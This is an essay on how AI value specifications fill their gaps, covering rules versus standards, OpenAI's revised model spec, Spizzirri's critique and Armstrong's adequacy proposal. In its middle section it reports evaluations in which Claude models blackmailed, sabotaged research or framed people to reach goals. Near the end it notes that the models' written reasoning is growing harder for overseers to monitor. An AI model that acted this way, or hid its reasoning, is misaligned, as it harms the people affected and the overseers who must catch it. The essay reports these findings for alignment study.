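Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is what he values and *p* is the process that turns his values into actions. They show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits his behaviour. One describes a man who never makes mistakes and wants to do exactly what he does. Simplicity therefore gives us no reason to choose the sensible explanation, which has to describe Sam's wishes and weaknesses separately.

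We need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong thinks people share many of them. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that people are less rational when they are drunk. A language model picks up such assumptions from what people write, so it can guess that Sam probably wants to quit. This is a good reply on Barnett's behalf, but the model also learns people's bad assumptions about which desires to ignore. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described enslaved people's urge to run away as a mental illness. A machine that had learned from him which desires were errors would have discounted their desire for freedom.

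### Contracts with gaps

Employers have always had to rely on incomplete instructions. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, listing even the foreseeable ones is expensive, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that an AI's reward has gaps for much the same reasons.

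Suppose a warehouse pays a worker for each box she carries, and somebody leaves a vase in her way. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that her employer, her colleagues and a court would all read the contract as forbidding her to smash things. A robot rewarded for each box has only that reward to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that can learn these unwritten terms from the surrounding community, as the worker did.

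A language model already knows most of the unwritten terms. But they work for the worker because she can guess them and also has reasons to follow them. She risks losing her job if she breaks the vase, and she may not want to break it.

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle most of the content in advance, and standards, which leave it to whoever judges the case. "Drive at no more than 30 mph" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules usually cost more to write and standards more to apply. Suppose a rule costs £500,000 to draft and £10 to apply to each case, and a standard costs £50,000 to draft and £100 to apply. The total costs are equal when the number of cases, *n*, satisfies:

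500,000 + 10*n* = 50,000 + 100*n*

This gives *n* = 5,000. With fewer cases, the standard is cheaper. With more, it is cheaper to work out the answer once and write it down.

If an AI model can apply either the rule or the standard for a penny, the standard is £450,000 cheaper however many cases there are. That removes one of the main reasons for writing detailed rules, but two drivers, or two models, may still disagree about what is reasonable.

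### Five values in place of detailed guidance

OpenAI moved some way towards standards on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its model spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that as models become more capable and their actions have larger consequences, they need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend and accepting human oversight.

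According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style so that models can adapt to each person's preferences. It also added guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what someone wants. Some firm defaults remain. For instance, a model can argue for one side of a question if a user asks it to, but not merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

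The revised spec is still far from a pure standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the absolute prohibitions unchanged from the previous version and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users essentially the same. He considers the two versions similar in practice. He also observes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

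That second criticism is serious, because a standard gets much of its meaning from examples. Suppose a user with little sailing experience asks for help planning a solo Atlantic crossing in a small boat. Respecting his agency is a reason to help, and minimising harm is a reason to discourage him. Helping someone with a birthday card satisfies both values, so an example about that would not help the model decide how to answer the sailor.

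The spec does directly address the conflict between following a user's literal words and guessing what he wants. A model that follows only the words is of little use in cases the user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from him. OpenAI says the model should point out what the user may have missed and let him choose. If he is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of his regret as his decision.

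### Teaching a model the reasons

Writing a standard doesn't give a model the judgement to apply it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Anthropic's models to behave well in situations nobody had described to them. It tested models in fictional situations where they had a strong goal and could reach it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of trials.

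The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved properly. They then improved the answers so that the AI more often explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

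| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Its training included no situations in which the AI itself was tempted, so these results give some reason to hope that judgement can cover what a specification leaves out.

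It is less clear that the reasons caused the improvement. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, misbehaviour was 19%. So advice alone did very little, and the improvement came from the rewriting. That step may have added better reasons, but it could also have added more care, a clearer picture of Claude's character or better answers. The experiments also used older models.

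Training on test-like cases gave more worrying results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without removing much of it. The hospital committee made a similar mistake when it tested its rule on the complaints the rule was based on.

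Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some methods generalise much better than others. But Anthropic already knew about those methods, and its interpretability team still regarded poor generalisation as common.

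### Does every fixed specification fail?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that if good training can't be relied on to fill the gaps in a specification, continuing to correct the text won't be enough either. He claims that no fixed statement of values, whether a formula, a constitution or a set of preferences learned from data, can by itself keep an AI reliably aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. He accepts that fixed specifications often work for limited tools that people monitor. His argument has three premises.

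The first premise is David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. A record that someone preferred one of two answers doesn't show whether she was expressing a deep conviction, acting on a whim or misreading the question. This is true, and close to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. But a developer can add a moral assumption, such as that people's considered judgements deserve weight. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the problem to the choice of assumption. He is right, but everyone with moral views has made such a choice, including anyone who would guide the constantly changing system he prefers. The premise therefore gives no special reason to reject fixed specifications.

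The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no utility function can represent them all. A specification can leave some options unranked, but Spizzirri objects that the system still has to pick one, and that picking means weighing the values. This matters less than he suggests, because a specification can be adequate if it rules out the terrible options and lets the system choose among the rest. If a judge could reasonably impose six months or eight, for example, she does nothing wrong by choosing seven. Spizzirri also admits that his own alternative would face the same choice whenever it had to act.

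His strongest premise is the third, that AI changes the world its specification was written for, and so changes what the words in it mean. For example, a developer trains an assistant to act only with a user's consent, defined as the user's explicit approval. As the assistant becomes part of the user's life, he grows attached to it and approves things he would otherwise have refused. "Consent" now covers both the approval he would have given anyway and the approval he gives because of his attachment. The specification doesn't distinguish them because its author had never needed to.

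A fixed text is at a disadvantage here. But some clauses should last very well, even though Spizzirri says that *any* fixed encoding will misfit the future. A ban on helping people make nerve gas still applies when millions of people use chatbots. A broad standard such as "do not exploit people's trust" would also cover a user who is attached to an assistant, even if the standard's author had never imagined such an assistant. How quickly a specification goes out of date depends on how fast the world changes and how broadly the author wrote it.

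The natural remedy is to revise the text regularly, as OpenAI does. Spizzirri thinks this replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system still pursues a fixed target between revisions. He wants an AI whose values and concepts keep developing as it deals with people. He concedes that critics could call this a placeholder for a solution, and that such a system's values might drift from ours or be manipulated. Drift and manipulation are large risks to accept to avoid a text that is a few months out of date. His argument is most persuasive for a system that changes the world faster than people can revise its instructions.

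Spizzirri says that a fixed system which stayed reliably aligned as it gained abilities and met new situations would refute his claim. However, no test could cover every new situation, so a defender of the claim could always say that the failure hasn't happened yet.

### An adequate answer

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong describes how an AI might turn one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. He thinks earlier attempts were too elegant, and that they either ignored most of what people value, as theories based only on pleasure do, or studied one tiny part of it in great depth, as the many papers on the trolley problem do. He asks only that the result be adequate. It must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any value she holds strongly must have a strong influence, unless her other values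 firmly oppose it.

Each value gets a weight from 0 to 100, and can support or oppose particular rewards. Suppose a woman likes bacon with a weight of 40 and wants to stay slim with a weight of 60. If she must either always eat bacon or never eat it, the AI helps her avoid it. If she also agrees, with a weight of 35, that she isn't worried about her body weight, the weight on staying slim falls to 25 and the AI serves bacon. Even at 80, that third value would only reduce the weight on staying slim to zero, because not worrying about her body weight doesn't necessarily mean she wants to be fat.

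The method has more trouble with questions she hasn't considered, such as whether to have liposuction. She might oppose it if someone tells her that "lazy people can cheat" this way, but favour it if they describe it as efficient. Armstrong proposes averaging over the views she might form in futures where nobody, including the AI, manipulates her. But he doesn't define those futures exactly, and he calls defining them a critical problem. Some people would also reject any values an AI worked out for them, because they don't like being told what they want.

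In *Very different very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong considers how an AI should weigh people's preferences against their pleasure. Intermediate weightings produce very different worlds, all of them acceptable. Counting only preferences is riskier, because people could get everything they chose and still be miserable. A drafter who accepts this needs only a weighting that avoids the extremes, not the one correct weighting.

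This seems a more sensible aim than a specification that is right about everything, but both parts of the definition have weaknesses. A slaveholder might regard abolition as a disaster by his current values, so somebody has to decide whose values define a disaster. Armstrong's AI would also maximise the reward function it worked out, which carries the same risk as the school board's order to maximise examined subjects. The outcomes would be safer if the AI used the function to reject bad plans and people chose among the rest.

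### What discretion costs

Discretion makes outcomes harder for the people affected to predict. A driver can tell from her speedometer whether she is doing 30 mph, but not whether a judge will consider her speed reasonable. Courts reduce this problem by publishing decisions and following earlier ones. A business that relies on an AI model has less protection, since the next version may apply the same words differently.

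Discretion is also harder to audit. An inspector can check compliance with a rule by looking at the facts, but to check compliance with a standard she has to make the same judgement herself. The three AI judges that applied OpenAI's earlier spec often disagreed, and they probably won't agree more under a version that relies more on judgement. In the 2023 debate, one commenter hoped that people could make AI systems think in words and then read their reasoning. Lindsey reports that reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

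The main drawback of discretion may be the power it gives the interpreter. In most legal systems, one body writes the law and another applies it, but an AI developer both writes the specification and trains the model that interprets it. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "the final authority" on its vision for Claude. But Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite answers to fit the constitution, so Claude's interpretation of it influenced what other models learned.

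Appeals also correct fewer errors when they go to another copy of the same model. Suppose two human judges each get 2% of cases wrong, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases (0.02 × 0.02). A second copy of a model may well repeat the first copy's mistakes, which would keep the rate close to 2%. Developers could send appeals to people or to very different models, though even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

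OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for having the spec is that AI should be something more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the text lets outsiders criticise it, as Mowshowitz did, but they can't tell from it how a model will weigh agency against harm when the sailor asks for help. According to Mowshowitz, the revised spec also tells models to report their disagreements with decisions while supporting human oversight. This resembles the limited power that Bentham gave judges over bad laws. If someone at OpenAI reads these reports, they would give the company a steady supply of cases that its drafters had missed.
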